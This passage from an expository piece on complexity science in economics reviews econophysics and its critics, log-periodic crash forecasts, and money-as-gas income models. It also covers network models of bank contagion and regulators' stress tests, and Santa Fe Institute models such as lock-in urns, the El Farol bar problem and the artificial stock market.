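McCauley defended not reading economics. He thought physicists were safer ignoring the standard textbooks, because economists had never properly tested the claims in them, and that knowing the older work was mainly useful for avoiding its mistakes. Shalizi also considers mainstream economics false, because experiments show that people are not the perfectly rational, selfish agents it assumes. But he points out that classical physics is false too, since it implies that ordinary matter should collapse in a flash of ultraviolet light. Physicists still learn it because it works very well under the right conditions. He thinks the economists' model of rational choice is likewise a tolerable approximation when decisions are simple.

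Physicists who ignored economists also missed work they might have enjoyed. Masahisa Fujita, Paul Krugman and Anthony Venables had explained how cities form from individuals' market decisions, using ideas about pattern formation that physicists also study. In June 2006 Shalizi could find only three citations of this work on the physicists' main preprint server, including one of his own.

### Weak statistics and the prediction of crashes

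Shalizi blames the weak statistics on how physicists divide their labour. Experimenters analyse data and theorists explain the results, so a theorist can finish a doctorate without any training in statistical inference. Statistical physicists do interpret simulation output, but if it is too noisy they can run the program for longer. An economist with 60 years of national accounts can't generate more data. Share prices, unlike crashes, are so plentiful that even crude methods often give the right answer, which helps explain why the market results lasted.

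From the mid-1990s the physicist Didier Sornette and several colleagues argued that crashes resemble phase transitions and that prices give warning of them. In their theory, traders imitate one another during a bubble. Buying raises the price, which attracts more buying, so the price grows faster than exponentially and cannot do so for ever. The logarithm of the price should follow an accelerating curve towards a critical time, with ripples that come closer and closer together:

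ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ).

Here P is the price, t is the date and t_c is the most likely end of the bubble. A is the logarithm of the price at that moment, B and α set the acceleration, and C, ω and φ set the size, spacing and starting point of the ripples. The cosine completes a cycle each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). If ω is about 9, this factor is about 2, so ripples 80, 40 and 20 days before the end will be followed by one at 10 days. Someone who recognises the pattern early enough can work out the date on which the ripples will converge.

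The analyst has to fit all seven parameters to the data and also choose when the bubble began. Prices go up and down anyway, so a curve this flexible can match many price histories. McCauley found the underlying idea interesting but complained that the model had far too many free parameters for anyone to refute it.

In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen (2001) presented 20 major cases and calculated how unlikely their run of predictions would be by chance, a calculation they called "crash roulette". James Feigenbaum, who had studied these patterns in share prices from the beginning, objected in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that they kept details of their method secret, so nobody could reproduce the results. He suspected that they rejected standard econometric methods because those methods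 didn't give the answer they wanted, and he compared the log-periodic patterns to the illusory canals of Mars.

A list of successes is also hard to judge without the failures. In 1996 Bouchaud co-wrote one of the first papers to treat financial crashes as critical points. Two years later, he and four colleagues reviewed that idea critically in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* and found no convincing theory behind it. They also disclosed that a log-periodic analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. The crash never came, and only some delicate trading prevented a loss.

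Sornette's group at ETH Zurich later designed a much better test. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) put each forecast in a sealed document and published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the document. They promised to open every document six months later, whatever the results. Of the four assets in the first round, Brazilian shares and gold left their bubbles within the predicted windows, by the group's own reckoning. A European corporate bond index had already slowed just before the forecast, and cotton was still rising with no clear change.

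The third round was much larger. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified 27 bubbles and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. They scored the forecasts themselves, on a scale from −1 to 1 that they called "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 of the 25 end dates the top score. At least 20 of these assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, and 21 of the 25 wider forecast windows began before that date. A single fall across world markets could therefore make many of the forecasts look right at once, so they amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests.

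The sealed documents dealt with the accusation of hiding failures. But the group had not precisely defined success in advance or decided how to measure whether its forecasts were better than chance. It also counted moderate corrections and changes of trend, because great crashes come only once or twice a decade and a proper test on those alone would take longer than most careers. To show skill, the forecasts would have to beat a simple rule, such as picking assets that had recently risen a lot and giving each a window of the same length.

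### The expectation of universal laws

McCauley agreed with the four economists that physicists expect universality without good reason, noting that the tail exponents of financial markets vary. The economists also warned that data from another common distribution, the lognormal, can look like a power law on a plot.

According to Shalizi, physicists have an understandable reason to expect that details don't matter. Many econophysicists had spent years working on phase transitions, where a very simple model can give exactly the right exponent for a real magnet, and it is natural to assume that the same holds elsewhere. Bouchaud (2009) states this assumption explicitly in *The (Unfortunate) Complexity of the Economy*, writing that "for large systems details do not matter much". Nobody has shown this for people who learn, plan and copy one another, and Shalizi complains that work on the Minority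 Game ignored experiments on how people really make such choices.

### Treating money like energy

The economists worried most about the models. When two molecules in a gas collide, one gains as much energy as the other loses. *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) applied the same rule to payments. In its simulations, everyone starts with the same amount of money. The computer picks two people at random, chooses one to pay the other, and moves the money if the payer can afford it. It repeats this many times. Nobody can create money, and in the basic version nobody can borrow.

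Let P(m) describe how common it is to hold an amount m. A payment of Δ takes a pair of people from holdings of m₁ and m₂ to holdings of m₁ − Δ and m₂ + Δ. Suppose that a payment and its exact reverse are equally likely for any given pair. The distribution then stops changing when as many pairs move one way as the other:

P(m₁)P(m₂) = P(m₁ − Δ)P(m₂ + Δ).

In logarithms, ln P(m₁) + ln P(m₂) stays the same when Δ moves from one person to the other. A step of size Δ must therefore change ln P by the same amount wherever on the scale it starts, so ln P is a straight line. The line must slope downwards, because otherwise the shares of the population could not add up to 1. This gives P(m) = Ce^(−m/T) for some constants C and T. Making the shares add up to 1 requires C = 1/T, and the average holding then works out as T, so

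P(m) = (1/T)e^(−m/T).

The share of people with more than m is e^(−m/T), where T is the average. If T is 100, the share with more than 300 is e^(−3), or about 5%. Only 37% have more than the average, and half have less than 69, although everyone started equal and nobody had any special skill.

The simulations gave the same curve whether each payment was a fixed sum or a random one, and even when the modellers added firms that borrow, hire workers and sell goods. But the result depends on payments being reversible. If each payer hands over a third of what she has, a payment back under the same rule does not restore the original balances, and the simulation produces a different curve with hardly anyone at zero. Yakovenko and Rosser accept that there is no fundamental reason to expect reversibility in an economy.

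Conservation describes a single payment well. If a customer pays a barber £20, she has £20 less and he has £20 more. Income works differently because it is a flow. When the barber spends the £20 on groceries, it becomes the grocer's income as well, and the same banknote can contribute to many people's incomes in a year. Total income also grows as people produce more, and at 3% a year it doubles in about 24 years. The model contains only exchange, so it cannot explain where the extra income comes from. Gallegati and his colleagues thought conservation might be reasonable for a society of hunter-gatherers but not for an industrial economy.

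Even the total amount of money is not fixed, since banks create it when they lend. McCauley called its conservation "a silly assumption", although he added that most leading econophysics groups had never made it. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko respond by counting debt as negative money. Someone who borrows £1,000 then has £1,000 in cash and −£1,000 in debt, so the total has not changed. But if people can borrow without limit, the distribution of money keeps spreading and never stabilises. Counting debt this way also differs from economists' definitions of money, which makes it hard to find suitable statistics. *Universal patterns of inequality* (2009) acknowledges that, ten years after the proposal, there were still no direct data on money holdings to test it.

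### Incomes that look exponential

Tax offices do publish income data, so Yakovenko and his colleagues turned to incomes. *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution* (Ludwig and Yakovenko, 2021) found that an exponential curve fits the incomes of more than 90% of American taxpayers. In 2018 the average income in this group was $57,000. A power law fit the top 4%, whose incomes were above roughly $185,000. *Statistical Physics Perspective on Economic Inequality* (Yakovenko, 2023) reports that incomes in 67 countries follow an exponential distribution when the very lowest and highest are left out. Yakovenko says economists did not know of this pattern before physicists found it.

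Three numbers can describe the whole American income distribution, which is useful. But this is not evidence for random exchange of money, because Ludwig and Yakovenko explain incomes differently. They assume that a wage earner's income changes by random amounts that do not depend on how much she already earns, which leads to an exponential curve. Rich people's incomes come more from investments, so the model has them change by random percentages, which leads to a power law. Neither assumption needs a conservation law. The economists' fourth objection therefore does not apply to this explanation, but only because it abandons the model of money as a gas.

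The model still needs its own test. It requires wage earners' incomes to fall slightly on average, apart from random ups and downs, because otherwise the distribution would never settle. That assumption needs some defence in a growing economy. A direct test would follow the same people's pay from year to year. Researchers have done this for top taxpayers in Japan, where the records support the idea that incomes change by random percentages, but such records are rarely public. The shape of the distribution can't show whether the model is right, because other researchers have fitted the lower part with lognormal and Gamma curves. McCauley's group stayed out of non-financial economics because he expected that, with so little data, too many unrelated models would fit.

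Yakovenko's best answer to the critics is a prediction about global inequality. In 2013 he and two colleagues measured inequality in energy use and carbon dioxide emissions per person with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient had been falling for decades, but they predicted that it would soon level off at 0.5, its value for an exponential distribution, because globalisation was mixing the world economy much as collisions mix a gas. Emissions data up to 2017 show it levelling off at about 0.5 soon after 2010. The forecast deserves some credit because it went against the trend and could easily have failed. However, it was tested on a single number over a few years, and a pause in the convergence between rich and poor countries could have many other causes.

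### Did economists guard their journals?

People inside the field have been nearly as harsh as its critics. Bouchaud wrote in a 2019 review that econophysics had produced perhaps not many very good papers and certainly too many very bad ones, and that its effect on mainstream economics was "very little". In *Ten years after “Worrying trends in econophysics”*, Ormerod (2016) found that physicists' ignorance of economics and weak statistics were still obstacles. Many physicists, he wrote, seemed to think good science would be enough to win recognition, and did not consider what policymakers need or have reason to use. Yakovenko was more hopeful in 2023, writing that econophysics was gradually entering mainstream economics.

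Bouchaud puts much of the blame on economists. He says that for years they insisted so rigidly on rational expectations and efficient markets that physicists could hardly have a constructive conversation with them. In 2009 he also complained that many economists did not accept computer simulation as valid science. I think his criticism of the dogma is fair, because the standard macroeconomic models of the time described mild fluctuations around a stable equilibrium and were therefore poorly suited to the crisis of 2008.

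The two fields published separately. In 2017, some two decades after econophysics got its name, Franck Jovanovic and Christophe Schinckus subtitled their book on econophysics and financial economics *An Emerging Dialogue*. But separate journals do not show which field excluded the other, because physicists may have sent economists few papers. Yakovenko and Rosser report that *Physical Review Letters* quite often rejected econophysics papers for not being physics, while some reputable economics journals had begun to accept them. Publishing in physics journals also made the first of the 2006 complaints more likely to persist, since a referee trained in physics would seldom know the older economics.

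Dogma is a poor explanation for the 2006 critique, because its authors opposed orthodox economics and had published in *Physica A* themselves. Orthodox economists were not always hostile to physics, either. Shalizi's favourite example is John Sutton, who borrowed an idea from thermodynamics to study how industries develop. Physicists can put an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine without knowing how it is built. Sutton looked for similar limits on the structure of industries, which would hold across a wide range of economic models, and then showed that real industries stay within them. Shalizi says that econophysicists took no notice of this work.

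## Did network models of bank failure help regulators?

In May 2006, before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the US National Academies invited ecologists and engineers to a conference on systemic risk, the danger that a whole financial system will fail and not just one firm. In *Ecology for bankers* (2008), May, Levin and Sugihara compared bank regulation to fisheries management. Fisheries scientists had long studied one species at a time, and changed their approach only after some major stocks collapsed.

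The New York Fed also commissioned a map of payments between American banks. On an average day, just over 5,000 banks took part. Each dealt with 15 others on average, while a few hubs dealt with thousands. The three ecologists admired the data but warned that payments might be the wrong network to study, because crises also spread through rumours, asset prices and debts between banks. The central bankers and economists who built the next models concentrated on those debts. They wanted to make banking safer, so the fairest test of their work is whether regulators now measure or reduce risk better.

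### How one failure brings down another

A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. If it loses more than that, it is insolvent. Imagine four banks that have lent to one another as follows:

| Bank | Capital | Loans to other banks |
|---|---|---|
| A | £8m | None |
| B | £8m | £10m to A |
| C | £8m | £6m to A and £6m to B |
| D | £8m | £5m to C |

Suppose a fraud ruins A and its lenders get nothing back. B loses £10m and fails. C survives its £6m loss on A, but fails when it loses another £6m from B's default. D then loses the £5m it lent to C but still has £3m of capital, so the failures stop there.

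If B had lent £5m to A and £5m to D instead, it would have survived, and so would C. Spreading loans over more borrowers therefore protects a lender, although each new loan also gives failures another way to spread. This makes banking unlike the flu outbreak described earlier. Gai and Kapadia (2008) point out in *Contagion in Financial Networks* that more contacts simply mean more infection in most models of disease. A person's chance of catching flu from one sick neighbour also doesn't depend on whether the other neighbours are sick, whereas C could have survived either default by itself.

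### More links, fewer but larger crises

The economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale had already compared four-bank networks in 2000 and found that they absorb a shock better when every bank lends to every other than when each lends to a single neighbour. Gai and Kapadia, who both had posts at the Bank of England, used mathematics from complex systems science to extend the analysis to large networks of any shape.

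In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, each bank has £100 of assets, including £20 of loans to other banks, and £4 of capital. A bank that divides its loans equally among j borrowers loses £20/j when one of them defaults. If j is below 5, the loss exceeds the bank's capital and the bank fails. Gai and Kapadia call such banks vulnerable. If each vulnerable bank that fails causes losses at, on average, more than one other vulnerable bank, the failures can multiply across the network, just as an epidemic can grow when each infected person infects, on average, more than one other.

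They generated 1,000 random networks of 1,000 banks for each average number of links, made one bank in each fail, and counted a crisis whenever more than 5% of the banks failed. With an average of three or four links, about 80% of the initial failures led to a crisis. With more than eight links, at most five in 1,000 did, but in each of those cases all 1,000 banks failed. Well-connected networks contain few vulnerable banks, so most failures don't spread. If enough banks do fail, though, the others suffer several losses at once, as C did. So a banking system that has survived large shocks may still collapse if a shock of the same size hits a different part of it.

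Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that the safest network for small shocks can be among the most dangerous for large ones. Suppose four banks owe one another large sums, and each has £2m to spare after paying its depositors and other outside creditors, who are paid before the other banks. One bank loses £7m, which leaves it £5m short. If it owes money equally to the other three, each loses about £1.7m and survives. If the banks instead owe money only within two separate pairs, the first bank's partner loses the whole £5m and fails.

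If the loss is instead £9m, the shortfall is £7m, or about £2.3m for each of the other three banks, so all four banks in the fully connected network fail. The separate pairs still lose only two banks, because the outside creditors of the failed pair absorb the rest. The separate pairs become safer once the loss exceeds £8m, the total that the four banks have to spare. This makes it hard to redesign a banking system in practice, because nobody knows the size of the next shock. The theorem also assumes that all banks have equal claims and debts, whereas real networks are much less regular. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks are particularly prone to contagion.

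### What DebtRank adds

In these models a loan keeps its full value until the borrower defaults. Real lenders start to worry much earlier. DebtRank, a method that Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, lets losses spread while every bank is still solvent. When a borrower loses some share of its capital, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same share. These write-downs reduce the lenders' own capital, so their lenders do the same:

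h_i = s_i + Σ_j (L_ij/E_i)h_j, up to a maximum of 1.

Here h_i is the share of bank i's capital lost in the end, s_i is the share lost in the initial shock, L_ij is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, and E_i is bank i's initial capital.

Suppose A in the table loses £2m, a quarter of its capital. B writes a quarter off its £10m loan and loses £2.5m, or 31% of its capital. C writes down its loans to both A and B and loses about £3.4m (42%), and D loses about £2.1m on its loan to C. No bank has failed, but a loss of £2m has cost the others another £8m. The default model would put their losses at zero. (The original DebtRank let each bank pass on losses only once. This calculation follows a later version, from 2015, which removed that limit.)

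DebtRank can therefore rank banks by the damage their troubles would do, even in a year without failures. But its proportional rule can greatly exaggerate the effect of small losses, because a bank that has lost a quarter of its capital is usually still very likely to repay its debts in full.

### Direct defaults turned out to be a small part of the problem

By 2011 researchers had simulated defaults using data on banks in many countries. Upper (2011) reviewed these simulations in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could destroy much of a banking system if they happened. He knew of no bank that had ever failed because of losses on loans to other banks. The 1974 collapse of the German bank Herstatt came closest to causing such a failure.

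This record is hard to interpret because governments usually step in first. Upper cites a study of 104 bank failures, almost three-quarters of which involved a bailout. At the end of 2006, the median bank in five of eight developed countries had lent other banks more than its entire capital, so direct contagion was at least possible. But many simulations assumed that ordinary creditors are always paid before other banks, which exaggerates contagion where the law treats them equally.

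Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young also concluded in 2015 that direct defaults alone seldom cause much contagion. They derived an upper limit on the probability of contagion that holds for a network of any shape. Acemoglu and colleagues object that the model leaves out outside creditors who are paid first, and that this omission limits how large a shock can be and so how far it can spread.

Banks that own the same assets can also fail together, even if they haven't lent each other anything. Andrew Haldane and Robert May illustrate this with a very simple model in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). Haldane was then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and May was the ecologist who had co-written the 2008 article. The model has two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset has a 1% chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If each bank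 holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If each holds half of both, Haldane and May's formula gives each bank a 0.02% chance of failing, but the two always fail together. Holding both assets therefore makes each bank 50 times less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both fail.

Failures from shared holdings can look like contagion because several banks collapse in the same week, but the remedies differ. A limit on lending between banks could stop losses from spreading through loans, but it would not protect two banks that hold the same bad mortgages.

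When a bank in trouble is forced to sell assets, their price falls and every other owner of those assets loses money. Haldane and May thought this channel "almost surely more important" than direct default. Losses on loans tend to shrink as more lenders share them, whereas losses from forced sales grow as more banks fail. They added that many people considered lost funding the most important channel in the recent crisis. When one bank stops renewing its loans to others, those banks run short of cash and call in their own loans.

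Modellers responded by adding these channels. Gai and Kapadia had already included forced sales in 2008, with a rule under which prices fall by 10% when banks sell a tenth of the system's assets. Each of their banks holds £80 of such assets against £4 of capital, so a 5% fall wipes out its capital. Prices fall that far once about one bank in twenty has failed and sold everything. Gai and Kapadia later worked on a model of banks that hoard cash. At the Bank of England, *Modelling fire sale contagion across banks and non-banks* extended the work on forced sales beyond banks, and Covi and Škrinjarić (2025), in *Beyond the Sum of Its Parts*, combined losses and cash shortages in one model of the British banking system.

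### What central banks adopted

Central banks began using these models early. Upper lists Austria's Systemic Risk Monitor, from 2006, and the Bank of England's RAMSI, from 2009, among the larger stress-testing models that included contagion between banks. He doubted that these models were suitable for stress tests, because the simulated banks did almost nothing to avoid failing.

The Bank of England is the clearest example of a regulator adopting ideas like DebtRank. Marco Bardoscia, the first author of the 2015 paper on DebtRank, joined its stress-testing staff and helped build a model in which lenders write down loans as borrowers become more likely to default. Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017) reported on the Bank's staff blog that regulators were using the model in the annual stress test of seven large British banks. According to their working paper, *The decline of solvency contagion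 risk* (2017), this risk fell from its peak in the crisis to a negligible level by 2015.

The US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 provided for limits on how much a large financial firm can have at stake with any single counterparty. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this as a policy motivated by concern about networks. The models are harder to credit for other reforms that Haldane and May recommended, such as making "super-spreader" banks hold more capital and sending more derivatives trades through central clearing houses. Governments were already working on central clearing when Haldane and May wrote.

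In the final report on its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) wrote that earlier model-based exercises had limited influence on policy, partly because they struggled to capture complex behaviour under stress. Upper had identified much the same weakness. For the new exercise, the Bank therefore asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms what they would do in an imaginary two-week market shock. It combined their answers, made the scenario worse in line with them, and asked some of the firms to reconsider.

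The answers showed that the firms' plans could not all work. Firms other than banks faced £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover possible losses. Many expected to borrow more against their government bonds, but the banks said they generally would not lend more at the start of the shock. In the corporate bond market, firms wanted to sell much faster than others were willing to buy. A map of existing loans could not have revealed this, because it would not include the loans that firms wrongly expected to get. Computer models still helped the Bank design the scenario and check the answers, and the Bank plans to invest more in them.

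The Bank is now running a second exercise, on private markets such as private equity and private credit. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reports that 46 firms are taking part and that the final report is due in 2027.

### Better measurement, but little proof of better prediction

None of this shows that network models predict crises better than simpler measures such as each bank's capital. The reported fall in contagion risk is an output of the Bank's model, so it can't confirm the model. The Bank says its 2024 exercise was not a forecast, and the results depended heavily on the starting date. Hedge funds, for example, were net lenders in the market for loans against government bonds in October 2023 but became large net borrowers during 2024.

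The physicist Neil Johnson replied to Haldane and May in *Nature* in 2011. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, he insisted that anyone proposing policies from a toy model should first validate it statistically, and compared skipping this step to flying in a giant paper plane. A proper test would rank banks before a crisis, once with the network model and once by capital alone, and compare both rankings with the banks' actual losses. Bailouts make this test difficult because they prevent many of the failures the model is supposed to predict.

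The evidence that network models improved policy is somewhat stronger but still indirect. Bardoscia and colleagues attribute nearly all of the fall in contagion risk to higher capital and smaller loans between banks, which regulators had good reasons to want even without a network model. But the model also showed that contagion risk increased in parts of the period from 2009 to 2012 while the banks' combined capital was steady or rising, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have thought the system was getting safer. The risk increased because of changes in which banks held the capital and which had lent to which.

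## What did the early Santa Fe Institute change in economics?

The Santa Fe Institute's economics programme included economists from the start, and so avoided one mistake of econophysics. The money came from Citicorp, whose chief executive, John Reed, was annoyed that his economists had failed to predict Latin America's debt crisis and was willing to pay for a new kind of economics. Fontana (2009), in *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics*, recounts that one of the institute's board members reported this offer at a fundraising meeting in March 1986.

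The conference that followed, from 8 to 18 September 1987, brought together ten economists and ten natural scientists. The physicist David Pines helped organise the meeting, and another physicist, Philip Anderson, chose the scientists. Kenneth Arrow chose the economists, although he had done more than almost anyone to establish general equilibrium theory, in which prices settle at levels that balance supply and demand in every market at once. The scientists asked why economists clung to perfect rationality, and Arrow asked why physicists considered a problem solved when the system had not settled down. Fontana repeats a story that Anderson responded to the economists' account of the world by asking, "And you guys really believe that?" Arrow said in 2009 that the two groups never really cohered.

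The institute nevertheless started a permanent programme in 1988 under the economist Brian Arthur. Arthur (2018) recalls in *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics* that when he asked for guidance, Reed answered that he could do anything, provided it concerned the foundations of economics and was not conventional.

Fontana divides the history of the institute's economics programme into three periods. Until 1988 the programme was "weakly heterodox", and Arrow expected it to supplement standard theory where that theory failed. From 1988 to 1996 it was "strongly heterodox", and some members hoped to replace standard theory. They pictured an economy that may never reach equilibrium, in which people differ, learn by trial and error and react to one another. In the "synthesis" period, from 1997 to 2004, the programme returned to the mainstream. Its best-known models mostly date from the middle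 period, though its most famous idea is older than the institute.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites are used first. Many other technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur argued that small early accidents can then determine which technology wins.

A simple example is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time you draw a ball at random, you return it with another of the same colour. If the first draw is blue, the urn then has two blue balls and one red, so the chance of blue rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second blue raises it to 3/4, and a red after that lowers it to 3/5. The teaching article *History Matters* explains that after k blues in r draws, the chance of another blue is (k + 1)/(r + 2). The proportions change less and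 less as the urn fills up, but nobody can predict where they will settle. Mailler (2023) shows that, from this starting point, every long-run share of red is equally likely.

For one colour to take over the urn, the chance of adding a ball of that colour must rise faster than its share. Suppose the chance of adding a blue ball is x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is blue's share. A 60% share then gives blue a 69% chance of being added next, and a 75% share gives it a 90% chance, so the urn ends up almost entirely one colour. Arthur studied such urns with two mathematicians in 1983. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), other mathematicians had published the same model in 1980. David Lane, one of that earlier group, later joined the Santa Fe programme.

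*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) applied the idea to two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer. Suppose that when A and B have the same number of users, the first type gets £10 more value from A and the second gets £10 more from B, and that each existing user of a technology adds £1 to its value for the next buyer. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another user. Lock-in to one technology or the other takes 121 purchases (11²) on average. Someone who knows every buyer's preferences but not the order in which they arrive cannot predict the winner, and the winner may not be the one that would have served people better in the long run.

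The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had become stuck with it even though August Dvorak's layout from the 1930s was faster. The Library of Congress (2023) describes a wartime US Navy test in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard reportedly raised production by about 74%. But Dvorak was then a Navy commander working on efficiency, and he held the patent on the keyboard. The US government tried his keyboard again in 1956 and decided to keep QWERTY.

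Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. At 5%, a typist saves about one hour in 21, so someone who needed 100 hours of retraining would have to do 2,100 hours' worth of typing to get the time back. Sticking with QWERTY may therefore be sensible. History still explains why QWERTY became the standard instead of another layout, but the example does not show that markets actually make the expensive mistakes that lock-in theory implies they can make.

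Economists also dispute how much credit Arthur deserves. According to IIASA, the research institute that issued the 1983 working paper, his ideas were so unorthodox that publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The trade economist Paul Krugman, in *The Legend of Arthur*, calls the story of a lone pioneer "pure fiction" and counts about 140 papers on increasing returns in mainstream journals by 1987. His *An Increasing Returns Chronology* adds that his own work on the subject had earned him tenure in 1982, a year before Arthur wrote a paper on it. Krugman had a stake in the dispute, but the dates support him on increasing returns in general. Arrow, in his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, identifies a narrower contribution, the emphasis on history and chance. That emphasis did catch on. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports that the published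 version of the 1983 paper has over 13,000 citations and appears in many economics and business courses.

### The El Farol bar problem

Arthur based his next well-known model on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only the attendance in past weeks and cannot consult one another. No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

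Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate lately. Average attendance settled at about 60, although individuals kept switching rules and attendance still fluctuated from week to week. Arthur concluded that people could coordinate without the perfect deductive reasoning that economists usually assumed, which he thought could not solve the problem at all.

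*The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities* (Zambrano, 2004) disputes the last point. Standard game theory does have a solution if people may choose at random, with probabilities such that nobody would gain by changing their own strategy. Zambrano proved that in any such equilibrium the median attendance is 60 and the average is within one of 60. In a 10,000-week run of Arthur's original program, the median was 60 and the average 59.07. Zambrano also showed that choosing the most accurate rule amounts to a form of learning that game theorists already knew.

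The equilibrium explains the average better than the fluctuations. If 100 people each went independently with a probability of 0.6, attendance would have a standard deviation of about 4.9, but in Zambrano's run it was 12.8. Attendance also crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected from a random sequence, so crowded and quiet weeks tended to alternate. Many people change their minds together because everyone reacts to the same past attendance.

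### The Minority Game

Physicists took up this question of fluctuations. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the bar problem to the Minority Game, whose rules Moro sets out in *The Minority Game*. In each round, an odd number of players, N, choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Players remember which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy specifies a choice for each history. With m = 3 there are eight histories and 2^8, or 256, possible strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

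Let σ² be the variance of the difference in numbers between the two sides. If everyone tossed a coin, σ²/N would be 1, and a lower value means that fewer places on the winning side go to waste. In simulations with two strategies per player, σ²/N depends on m and N only through the ratio

α = 2^m/N.

With 101 players and a memory of two rounds, α is 0.04. So few histories are possible that many players have similar tables and choose the same side, and the group does worse than if everyone tossed coins. With a memory of five rounds, α is 0.32, close to the critical value of about 0.34, and the players do better than coin-tossers even though each is selfish. With a memory of ten rounds, α is about 10, and the results are close to random again. The critical value marks a phase transition. According to *Minority Games* (2008), when α is below it, recent results don't help predict the next winner,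 but when α is above it, one side is more likely to win after some histories than others.

The Minority Game is excellent statistical physics, and several versions have exact solutions, but its use for understanding markets is more doubtful. *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, makes the game resemble a market by treating the two sides as buying and selling. It adds "producers", who trade for outside reasons, and lets speculators stay out when they see no profit. With enough speculators, the model produces fat tails, clusters of turbulent trading and crashes. Economists call these recurring patterns "stylised facts" and expect any good model of markets to reproduce them.

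The match was a weak test, because the physicists already knew the patterns and adjusted the parameters to bring the tail exponent close to the real one. They also reported that the fat tails, the clusters and the phase transition all disappear if the speculators take even approximate account of how their own orders move the price. Real trading firms do allow for this impact. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* notes that the stylised facts also fade as the simulated market gets larger, a difficulty that other market models share.

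### The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market

The programme's most ambitious model also had learning traders, but it included a proper price. Arthur, the computer scientist John Holland, Blake LeBaron, Richard Palmer and Paul Tayler built a computer market in which traders divide their money between a safe asset and a share that pays a varying dividend. Each trader has a set of rules of the form "if the market looks like this, expect that price". Some conditions concern fundamentals, such as the price compared with the dividend, and others are technical, such as whether the price is above its recent average. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a method Holland had pioneered, discards each trader's worst rules and replaces them by combining and randomly altering the better ones.

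*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) explains that the market had two regimes, depending on how fast traders learned. When the algorithm ran every 1,000 time steps, traders found the solution that standard theory predicts, and technical rules did not become established. When it ran every 250 steps, technical rules survived alongside fundamental ones because enough traders used them to make their forecasts partly self-fulfilling. This seemed to reconcile economists' view that studying price charts was useless with the fact that many traders did it.

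Norman Ehrentreich re-examined the code in the 2000s and found that a biased mutation step had produced some of the result. Most rules began with few conditions, and random changes added conditions more often than they removed them. Technical conditions therefore accumulated whether or not they helped anyone, and did so faster when the algorithm ran more often. Accumulation caused only by this bias is not evidence about real traders. With an unbiased mutation step, technical trading no longer took hold even when learning was fast.

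Newer models make this kind of error easier to catch. *Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) describes a market of 120 traders, each with 16 inherited traits, such as overconfidence and a tendency to follow the herd. Every 20 trading days, the program breeds a new generation from the more successful traders. The modeller can change the selection rule, for example by choosing the 24 traders with the best risk-adjusted returns or by also penalising heavy borrowing. If a pattern disappears when the rule changes, it probably reflects the algorithm more than it reflects markets.

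### The double auction tournament

In 1990 John Rust, John Miller and Palmer held a tournament for trading programs at the institute. Thirty programs competed for $10,000 in a double auction, where buyers call out bids while sellers call out asking prices. Each buyer had a private value for the goods and each seller had a private cost, and they earned the difference between that figure and the price. In each round the programs could first name prices, and then those with the highest bid and the lowest asking price could accept a deal.

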